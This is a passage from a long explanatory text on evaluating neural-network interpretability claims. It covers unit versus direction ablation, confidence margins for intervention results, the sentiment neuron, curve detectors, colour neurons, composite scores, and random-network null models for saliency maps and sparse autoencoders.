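Neuroscientists have dealt with the same problem by silencing more than one area. Hu and colleagues give the example of a mouse brain region that prepares movements and has a copy in each hemisphere. When experimenters briefly silenced one copy, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered, whereas after they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could evidently restore the other, which experiments on only one side could not have shown.

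The opposite mistake is also possible, because an unselective unit may be indispensable. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two neurons, each of which is on or off. The correct answer is "class 1" when exactly one of them is on and "class 2" otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither neuron alone provides any information about the class, so both have a selectivity of zero. Yet together they determine the answer, and if either one is removed, the network can do no better than chance.

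#### Removing a feature from a whole layer

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much the results for a unit and a feature can differ. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units follow simple logical rules. Each of these units calculates two values between 0 and 1, *A* and *B*, and combines them as *A* × *B* ("A and B") or *A* × (1 − *B*) ("A but not B"). This design makes a few units unusually easy to interpret. For instance, one pair in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas, from content words such as "Nintendo".

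Removing this unit's contribution, or flipping its *B* value, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A change of 0.001 nats is like lowering the probability of the correct next word from 20% to 19.98%.

Oskin then removed the *feature* from the layer's whole output. If **h** is the list of numbers the layer produces and **v** is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the new output is

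**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**) **v**

For example, let **h** be (3, 1) and **v** be (0.6, 0.8). Then **h** · **v** is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the formula subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new output has no component along **v**, regardless of how many units contributed to that component before.

Removing this direction raised the model's loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For a feature that marks sentence boundaries, the increase was 228 times as large. Oskin concludes that when one of these readable units is active, the model is using the feature it represents, even though the model can do without the unit itself. Researchers should therefore ablate directions rather than units to find out what a network uses.

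The large ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because a layer's activity is usually concentrated in a small share of its possible directions, and a random direction may contain almost nothing to remove. A direction with as much activity as the feature would be a fairer comparison. The location of the damage is more informative. The loss was concentrated at the relevant words for both features, by a factor of 4.2 for sentence boundaries but only 1.6 for function words. All of these results come from one small model with an unusual design.

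Oskin's experiments on whole blocks of units show redundancy more directly. Removing the logical units from one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to about 3.5 nats. Removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16 nats. If the layers did independent work, the two figures should have been similar.

But a researcher can explain away any failed prediction by saying that the network has a backup, and could do so for the failed single-neuron swaps in GPT-2 XL. Anyone who offers this explanation should say which other units form the backup and then show that removing them all together has the expected effect.

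### How certain is a measured effect?

An intervention experiment tests a limited number of inputs, and researchers usually report the result as a single average with no margin of error. They also tend to check results as they come in and stop when these look convincing, which makes chance findings more likely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical method that accounts for both the limited sample and the early stopping.

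The researcher first has to state which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and to choose a score between 0 and 1. For swapping, one such score is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A language model given the text "Mary and John went to a shop. John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Suppose its preference for "Mary" over "John" is 3 on this text (the clean run) and −1 on a version with the names changed (the corrupted run). Copying some activations from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the preference to 2.6. The recovery, which is the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the copying restores, is (2.6 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.9.

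For a number of tests *n* that the researcher fixes in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. With 95% confidence, the true average is within

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*)

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests, this is 0.043. A researcher who wants to check the result after every test and stop at any point needs a wider margin, and the simplest version of Asiaee's method gives 0.095.

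A second version is much more precise when the scores vary little. It tests whether the true average could be 0.90 by simulating a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the scores will differ from 0.90. If the true average is 0.90, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so reaching 20 dollars rules out 0.90. On GPT-2 Small, the margin after 2,000 tests was about 0.005 with this version and 0.070 with the simple one. Groups of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered 96% to 97% of the model's preference for the right name. For the smallest group, 110 tests were enough to establish a recovery of at least 90%.

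The statistics can't make up for a badly chosen intervention. Asiaee cut a layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256 and compared the smaller networks with the original while swapping activations in both. The best of the smaller networks agreed with the original 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of a swap, but agreement fell to 69% when the chance was 50%. A paper could report either figure as the quality of the same simplification. Asiaee also stresses that the method makes an estimate reliable but can't establish that the score captures the network's real causal structure.

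A search through many units also needs a correction for the number of candidates, as in the search for grandmother cells. Zhou and colleagues tested AlexNet on 200 photographs of each kind of scene. For one unit and one scene chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 19 points for a fall in accuracy. After correcting for all 256 units in the layer and all 365 scenes, the margin is about 39 points. The 50-point fall for waterfalls exceeds the corrected margin, but the 23-point fall for youth hostels exceeds only the uncorrected one. The fall for youth hostels may well be real, since the corrected margin is very cautious and the same unit also affected bedrooms, but confirming it would take a new set of youth hostel photographs.

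## Units tested in several ways: sentiment, curves and colour

Researchers have tested most of the units described so far in only one or two ways. A few have been studied much more, including a unit that tracks whether a review is favourable, a family of units that respond to curves, and five units that respond to colours. Two kinds of evidence about the sentiment unit seem at first to contradict each other.

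### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. It read one character at a time and had 4,096 units in its state. It learned only to predict the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

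The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using the model's state at the end of each review. One unit stood out for how much it contributed. On film reviews from the website IMDB, its values formed two separate clusters, one for each kind of review. A single cutoff on its value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

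They also tested a causal claim by fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. With the unit at 1, the model produced lines like "Best hammock ever!" and at −1 lines like "A waste of time and money." Every negative sample contained a complaint, but some also contained praise, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The samples are strong evidence that the unit influences sentiment, but the size of the effect is less clear because the researchers neither had the samples rated blind nor compared the effect with that of fixing other units.

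Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, took the same trained model and removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs. They retrained the classifier each time and tested it on four collections of reviews:

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit removed | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences about films) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
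| MR (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| CR (product reviews) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, and the remaining 4,095 units did better than the sentiment unit alone in all four collections. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 random units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. They suggest that the unit hinders the classifier on SST, but the 0.11-point gain from removing it could easily be chance.

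#### How both results can be true

The comparison by Radford and colleagues measures how much the other units add to the sentiment unit. They may add very little even if they contain a lot of information about sentiment, and they could contain that much without any one of them being as good as the sentiment unit.

One unit can be nearly sufficient for classifying the sentiment of reviews without being necessary, because many weaker units together can also indicate sentiment. Suppose that 51 units each indicate the right sentiment for only 60% of reviews, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote among them would be right about 93% of the time. The errors of real units are not independent, so a classifier would need more of them to reach that accuracy.

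The choice of reviews also matters. On IMDB, where Radford and colleagues tested the single unit, the other units add only 0.8 points to its score. On the other three collections, they add 3 points or slightly more.

Neither result shows whether the *language model* needs the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only after the model had finished reading. While the model read, the unit's value at each character could influence the other units at the next, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from the sentiment unit. Retraining also allowed the classifier to find substitutes. To test whether the model relies on the unit, researchers would have to fix it at its average while the model reads and measure how well the model predicts the next characters, particularly in words that express an opinion. For now, the generated reviews are the best evidence that the model uses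 the unit.

The unit seems to recur across training runs. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the model and again found one strongly predictive unit, as did a team at NVIDIA. In both models the sign was reversed, so high values meant an unfavourable review.

#### Sentiment of what?

Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST. Accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, hardly better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten positive words lowered accuracy to 50.30%. When the classifier used the average state over the whole text instead of the final state, the extra words had little effect on accuracy.

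These classifiers used all the units, so the test does not isolate the sentiment unit. But Radford and colleagues had described the unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and they suspected that the model focused on the last few sentences of long texts. "The sentiment of the most recent text" is therefore probably a better explanation of the unit than "the sentiment of the review". Most ordinary reviews end with the same sentiment they began with, so they can rarely be used to tell the two explanations apart.

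### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 has ten units in one of its early layers that seem to respond to curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose to study them because curves are only slightly more complicated than straight edges, which most researchers agree that networks detect, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. They separate four claims:

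- **Causality:** the units respond to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to appear with curves.
- **Generality:** they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- **Purity:** they have no meaningful second function.
- **Family:** together they cover every angle.

"Causality" here refers to what makes the unit respond, so all four are input claims.

Olah and colleagues list seven arguments for the curve detectors. Each rests on a test that could have gone badly for them:

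| Test | Result that would have counted against the claim | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images without curves, or with a second pattern | Curves every time, even in images made to differ from one another |
| Photographs from the dataset | Strong activations without curves | Curves at strong activations, and flatter or tilted curves at moderate ones |
| Drawn curves | An equally strong response to straight lines or corners | A strong response only near the expected angle |
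| Rotated photographs | Angles that no unit covers | As one unit's activation fades, the next unit's rises |
| Weights into the units | Large weights from unrelated units | Mostly weights from line detectors and simpler curve detectors |
| Weights out of the units | Use mainly by units that have nothing to do with curves | Use by units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Hand-built replacement | No response to curves | A response similar to that of the real units |

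The tests make up for each other's weaknesses. A plain drawn curve can raise the activation of unit 379, the one the researchers studied most closely, to 24 standard deviations above its average. Photographs alone might suggest that the unit detects clocks, because many of the photographs that activate it most show them. In the next layer, drawings made one unit seem to respond to upward curves and, for no obvious reason, to two other angles. Photographs revealed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant.

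The drawings also revealed two complications. First, curve detectors respond weakly to straight edges in the right orientation, and to corners if one side lines up with the preferred curve. Cammarata and colleagues consider this a natural extension of how the units detect curves, since an edge is like a curve with an infinite radius. If they are right, the response should rise as a corner is gradually rounded off, and it did when they drew a series of such shapes. Second, the units respond to a wide range of curves but not reliably, since tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

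Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested their understanding of the curve units by setting the weights of a small replacement network by hand, following the method they thought InceptionV1 had learned. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units approximate the real ones on drawn curves across a range of radii and angles. A wrong account of the method could easily have produced units that ignored curves or responded to every edge. The match shows that the proposed method is enough to detect drawn curves, but the real units may also do something else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what many of the smaller weights are for.

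Only the outgoing weights are evidence of how the network uses the units, and weights are weaker evidence than an intervention. Ablating curve-selective units would test this use directly. Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis is that doing so should mostly harm the recognition of round objects.

#### Images that barely activate the unit

Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because it depends on what happens when the activation is low. Unit 379 is active at about 11% of positions in the dataset's images, usually only weakly. To see what causes these activations, Cammarata sampled over 800 image patches equally from each range of activation. He then sorted them by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves that differed from the unit's preferred angle by more than 45 degrees.

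The strongest activations almost always came from curves. Many of the patches that produced weaker activations seemed to contain no suitable curve. The researchers then drew the features in the previous layer that had contributed to each activation, and these drawings revealed faint curves in many of the patches. They conclude that the unit sometimes detects curves better than a person does. This may be true, but the argument is partly circular. The features that feed into the unit are mostly lines and simpler curves, so a drawing of them will tend to look like a curve whatever was in the patch. The conclusion would be more convincing if someone who had not seen the drawings also found the faint curves.

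Another difficulty is that most of the patches labelled as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, and for that reason they give no precision–recall curve. To see how large the effect of such errors could be, suppose that a million patches include 2,000 clear curves at the right angle, all of which activate the unit, and 890,000 other patches that do not. If the labeller mistakes 1% of those 890,000 for curves, there are 8,900 false curves, and only 18% of the patches labelled "curve" activate the unit. A unit that responds to every clear curve would then appear to miss most curves. A unit that did miss most curves could produce the same figure, so more careful labels would be needed to tell the two apart.

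Cammarata and colleagues instead weight each patch by its activation, reasoning that stronger activations have more influence on later layers. Three patches with an activation of 30 then count as much as ninety patches with an activation of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activation. They call the measure conservative and think that labelling errors and noise may explain the other 45%, but that is a large share to attribute to errors and noise. The evidence that the unit responds *only* to curves is much weaker than the evidence that it responds to curves, which is about as good as any in the field.

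This work took months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. They argue that most units don't need so much study, since they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. Their first guess was right in this case, but first guesses can be wrong, as with the supposed dog-head detector that turned out to respond to fur.

### Five colour neurons

For years, researchers have reported units that respond to particular colours. *Color Representation in CNNs* used photographs and altered versions of them to measure how individual units respond to colour. A common measure is the colour selectivity index, which *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) describes. To calculate it, researchers take the 100 image patches that most activate a unit, convert them to greyscale, and measure how much the activation falls. A large fall means the unit's response to those patches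 depends on colour. The index does not show which colour the unit responds to, or how it responds to the many patches outside the top 100.

*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes that an interpretation of a unit should meet three criteria at once: completeness, falsifiability and relevance. The tests combine ablation, artificial images, the sorting of natural images into categories, and changes to the input. Five units pass, across ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32.

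Some of the five respond in ways that the usual methods could easily miss. The paper includes inhibitory units, whose activation falls when a certain colour appears. The twenty photographs that most activate a unit inhibited by green might have nothing in common except a lack of green, which few people would notice. The paper also includes bimodal units, which prefer two separate parts of the spectrum, so a label naming a single colour would be incomplete.

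Colour suits this kind of study because a researcher can change an object's colour without changing its shape. It is much harder to change whether something is a dog without changing anything else. Many units in an untrained ResNet-50 seem to respond to colour, so colour selectivity alone is unremarkable, and the ablation is an important part of the protocol.

The significance of passing a test depends on its threshold. Curve unit 379 would pass a completeness test that required its explanation to account for half of the unit's total activation, but would fail one that required 90%.

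The paper concludes that people can understand single units under rigorous standards. Its five examples are enough to show that some units can be understood, but they give almost no information about how common such units are. The estimate would be very different if the five came from ten candidates than if they came from 5,000. To estimate the share, a researcher would have to choose units at random and report the failures as well. If 5 of 60 random colour-selective units passed, the estimate would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 18%. Even this would apply only to colour-selective units in the networks tested, not to units that respond to other features, such as dogs.

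### Combining the evidence into one score

With several kinds of evidence for each unit, it is tempting to combine them into a single number. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis, does this for ten units in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All ten come from one layer of 2,560 channels, and Bocini chose them for their high selectivity. The composite, called InterpScore, is the plain average of four parts, each between 0 and 1:

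- **Selectivity** is roughly the chance that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it.
- **Causal effect** measures how far CLIP's final summary of an image moves when the unit's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- **Robustness** compares the unit's average activation on clean images with its average on distorted images that people still recognize.
- **Human recognizability** is the share of strongly activating images in which people name the concept. These include images synthesized to activate the unit.

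The table gives the results for six of the ten units.

| Concept | Selectivity | Causal effect | Robustness | Recognizability | InterpScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
| Donald Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 | 0.533 |
| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 | 0.533 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 | 0.484 |
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 | 0.454 |
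| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 0.361 |

The units have identical selectivity (first column), so a researcher who measured only that, and not the other three properties, might trust them all equally. The other columns show that distorting the images changes the average activation of the puppies unit drastically, and that of the fire unit much less. The ranking of the units hardly changed when Bocini ran the evaluation with two different random seeds.

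Averaging the parts loses much of this information. The Trump and sailboat units have the same InterpScore, but the Trump unit has twice the causal effect, and people recognize the sailboat images far more often. The better choice depends on whether someone wants to change the model's behaviour or wants a unit that is easy to explain. A unit with a perfect score on three parts and no causal effect would get 0.75, well above every unit in the study.

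Equal weights also don't give the parts equal influence. Selectivity is almost the same for every unit, so it cannot affect the ranking. Recognizability varies about three and a half times as much as causal effect, so it largely determines the order. Across the ten units, InterpScore correlates at 0.86 with recognizability. Leaving out causal effect gives a score that correlates at 0.97 with the original.

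Recognizability is also a questionable measure of whether people understand a unit. Participants typed two words for the main thing in each image. Unlike participants in the forced-choice task, they did not have to predict the unit's response. The result depends on the images and on people's choice of words. Someone who types "dog" for a picture of a puppy has recognized it, but the answer counts only if the scoring accepts "dog" as a synonym. The causal part has a similar problem, because it counts any change in CLIP's summary of the image, even one unrelated to the concept.

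Bocini argues that the composite is better than selectivity because it varies more between units and because, even without the human part, it agrees better with human recognition. The first point is weak because selectivity is 1 for every unit, so almost any other measure would vary more. For the second, the thesis reports a rank correlation of 0.33, which is not statistically significant for ten units (p = 0.35), and the correlation calculated from its table is only about 0.09. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal effect and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the correlation calculated from the table is roughly zero.

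Bocini recommends publishing the four parts alongside the average, which solves most of the problem. One could also require a minimum score on each part, much as the colour study requires a unit to meet all three criteria, so that a high score on one part can't offset a failure on another. Even then, some pairs of results are more informative when reported separately. If the sentiment unit scored 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.05 for necessity, its average would be 0.5, the same as for a unit that was moderately good at both. Only the separate scores would show that the model stores sentiment in more than one place.

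## Checking the tests on random networks and repeated runs

To interpret a score, researchers need to know what the same test gives when there is nothing to find. Bocini's ten CLIP units all had a selectivity of 1.000, but this would be much less impressive if the best units in an untrained CLIP reached it too. An untrained network is one kind of null model, a comparison system that lacks the structure a researcher claims to have found. If a method finds equally good explanations in an untrained network, its results on the trained one are not evidence of learning.

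### Saliency maps and random weights

A well-known test of this kind checks saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network has to change when the weights do. Their simplest example is a function that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights are 3 and −1, a map of how sensitive the output is to each input is (3, −1), so changing the weights changes the map.

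For real networks, researchers put random weights in all the layers or in one layer at a time and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the weights or the training data. Their maps can still look convincing, because an outline of the main object is a plausible explanation of almost any classification.

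However, the result of this test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps for a random network looked clearly different. In an image with only one object, a correct map and an outline of the object may look the same. Similar results from trained and random networks can therefore also mean that the test inputs were too simple.

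### A dead salmon and a random language model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake with BERT. The paper gives the model random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averages the activations over each sentence. Some directions in the model's layers correlate significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether the review is favourable, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicts this better than chance.

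A classifier can predict sentiment from the vectors of a random BERT, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment. A random BERT still gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence partly reflects which words the sentence contains. The classifier can then learn that "awful" indicates negative sentiment.

The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on many random networks as well and calculate

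*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

Suppose unit 142, the invented wheel unit, scores 0.93, and in 3 of 100 random networks the best channel scores at least as high. Then *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both the 3 and the 100 prevents a *p* of zero, which no finite number of random networks could be enough to show.

When the paper applied this test to the trained BERT, every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of the network. The advantage over the random versions grew in the later layers, and a test with only 1,000 sentences could have missed a modest advantage. Still, a comparison with guessing alone would have produced a positive result for every layer.

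### Testing 10,000 units at 5%

The number of tests is another, simpler cause of the correlations in the random BERT. If a researcher checks 10,000 units for a response to wheels and accepts any unit with *p* below 0.05, about 500 will pass even if none of them responds to wheels.

If 200 units really do respond and the test catches them all, about 5% of the other 9,800 will also pass. That is 490 units, so 71% of the 690 "wheel units" are false. There are two common corrections:

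- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each unit then needs a *p* below 0.000005, and the chance of even one false wheel unit is at most 5%.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** allows some false units but keeps their average share of the accepted ones to 5%. The researcher sorts the units by *p* and finds the last one in the list whose *p* is no more than 0.05 × (its rank) / 10,000, then accepts it and all the units before it. The 200th unit, for example, needs a *p* of 0.001 or less.

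Bonferroni correction works poorly with random networks because it requires so many of them. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, and reaching 0.000005 would take 199,999. Comparing each unit with the *best* unit in each random network requires far fewer networks and already accounts for the search among units. With 100 random networks, a unit passes if the best unit matches or beats it in no more than four.

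A correction accounts only for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expects one to remove the correlations in its random BERT, but it can't remove a real effect that a random network also has, such as the classifier's ability to detect sentiment from a list of words.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Even a result that beats every null model may fit more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a deeper problem than noise, and gives a minimal example that applies to the earlier case of units 142 and 87, where either wheel unit is enough to produce "car". With unit 87 zeroed, unit 142 is enough to label every photograph correctly, and the same is true of unit 87 when unit 142 is zeroed. "Unit 142 does it", "unit 87 does it" and "either one does it" all fit these results perfectly, and choosing the simplest explanation leaves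 a tie between the first two.

The researcher needs a different experiment, because more photographs would not help separate the two explanations. If the researcher forces unit 87 to be active on a photograph of a field, the network outputs "car", which refutes the claim that unit 142 alone is responsible. Forcing unit 142 on refutes the claim for unit 87 in the same way. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one.

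### SAE features in untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on SAE features. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared several versions of each:

- the trained model;
- three random versions: the model as it was before training, one with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one that did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output);
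- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent vector.

They trained SAEs on the layers of each version, picked 100 features from each SAE at random, and had a Llama model explain them. They scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The score therefore separates both versions from the control, but a consistent vector for each word seems to be nearly enough for a high score.

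The features themselves looked different. In the random networks, many were active on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The Llama model's explanation was that this feature responds to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. The control, whose features were meaningless, had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Stronger evidence is a feature that is active on many different tokens and still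 has an explanation that scores well, and only the trained model had such features.

The paper's title is a little too sweeping. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions scored relatively low, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained networks, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming SAEs learn nothing extra.

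### What a tie with a random network means

If a feature is active only on "trainers", an explanation that says so can be true and deserve its high score, even in an untrained network. But the tie between the trained and random networks undermines the claim that the score shows something the network learned.

Random networks can have such features because the structure is already in the text. Suppose a layer's activations are **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and **D** holds the features' directions. A random layer that multiplies **x** by a matrix **W** produces **WDz**. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with ReLU can make their inputs easier to express with few features. They leave open which effect explains their results.

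*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two more experiments that show how to separate what the network adds from what is already in the input. Classifiers could read parts of speech from every layer of BERT, but only those using the middle layers did better than classifiers using random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but most of it comes from the identity of each word, which random layers preserve.

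The other experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved it, and the difference between the two was clearly significant by the last few layers. Because this null model kept the trained embeddings, it measures what the later layers add, not how much geography the embeddings learned. A researcher therefore has to choose a null model that fits the claim, and needs different ones to test "the network learned this" and "this layer computes this".

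### Freezing part of an SAE at random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and introduced randomness into the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is on a given input, and its decoder holds the direction each feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations.

#### Known features

They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and measured explained variance and recovery. Explained variance is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the data perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Recovery depends on the cosine similarity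 between each true direction and the nearest one in the SAE, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles.

When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9% of them.

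In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. At the frequencies used in this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can rebuild much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features.

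#### Random parts on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with three handicaps:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start.

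The best of these scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. (The main text gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.) Here the score is a language model's detection accuracy on 100 passages. The table gives three other scores for the BatchTopK design. "Best single feature" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature to recognize a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. "Causal editing" tests whether swapping features can change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for the language Parisians speak.

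| SAE | Explained variance | Best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on every score. Across their tables, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for the best single feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with only three training runs of each. The gaps are often surprisingly small, though.

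The soft-frozen SAE can also learn quite a lot about where the useful directions are, so its decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any useful direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

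For claims about what activates a feature, the frozen encoder is the fairest null model, because the other two baselines let the encoder learn. It did much worse on automated interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, which suggests that the score does reflect learning in the encoder. But 30% is still a large share for random patterns, so a handful of well-explained features could have come from an SAE like this one. Korznikov and colleagues found that the baselines' best features included ones for expressions of future deadlines and for words about kindness. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

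### Scores that separate trained from untrained SAEs

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. Of the scores they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

The matching score uses F1 to measure how well features match human labels. Because an SAE may split one concept among several features, the method looks for small groups of features that match a label together. Suppose 10 photographs show a bird with a striped belly. Feature A is active on 6 of them and on nothing else, so its F1 is 0.75. If feature B is active on the other 4 and on one unrelated photograph, "A or B" has an F1 of 0.95. The method keeps adding the feature that best covers the examples the group still misses, and stops when F1 no longer rises.

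A larger SAE has more features to choose from, so it will score higher by chance alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same search on an untrained SAE of the same size and subtract its score.

Their other score, TAPAScore, uses pairs of generated images that differ in one labelled attribute. If a bird's belly changes from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. A feature that is only correlated with striped bellies, perhaps because it responds to the reeds where those birds tend to sit, should stay the same. The two scores can rank SAEs differently. Larger SAEs tended to match the labels better but respond less reliably to the changes, and medium-sized ones did best overall.

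An untrained SAE is easier to beat than the frozen baselines on Gemma, in which half of the SAE was still trained. The trained and untrained SAEs were also applied to the same trained image models. The result therefore shows that these scores detect the effect of training the SAE, but not that they would distinguish a trained image model from a random one.

### Functions with known descriptions

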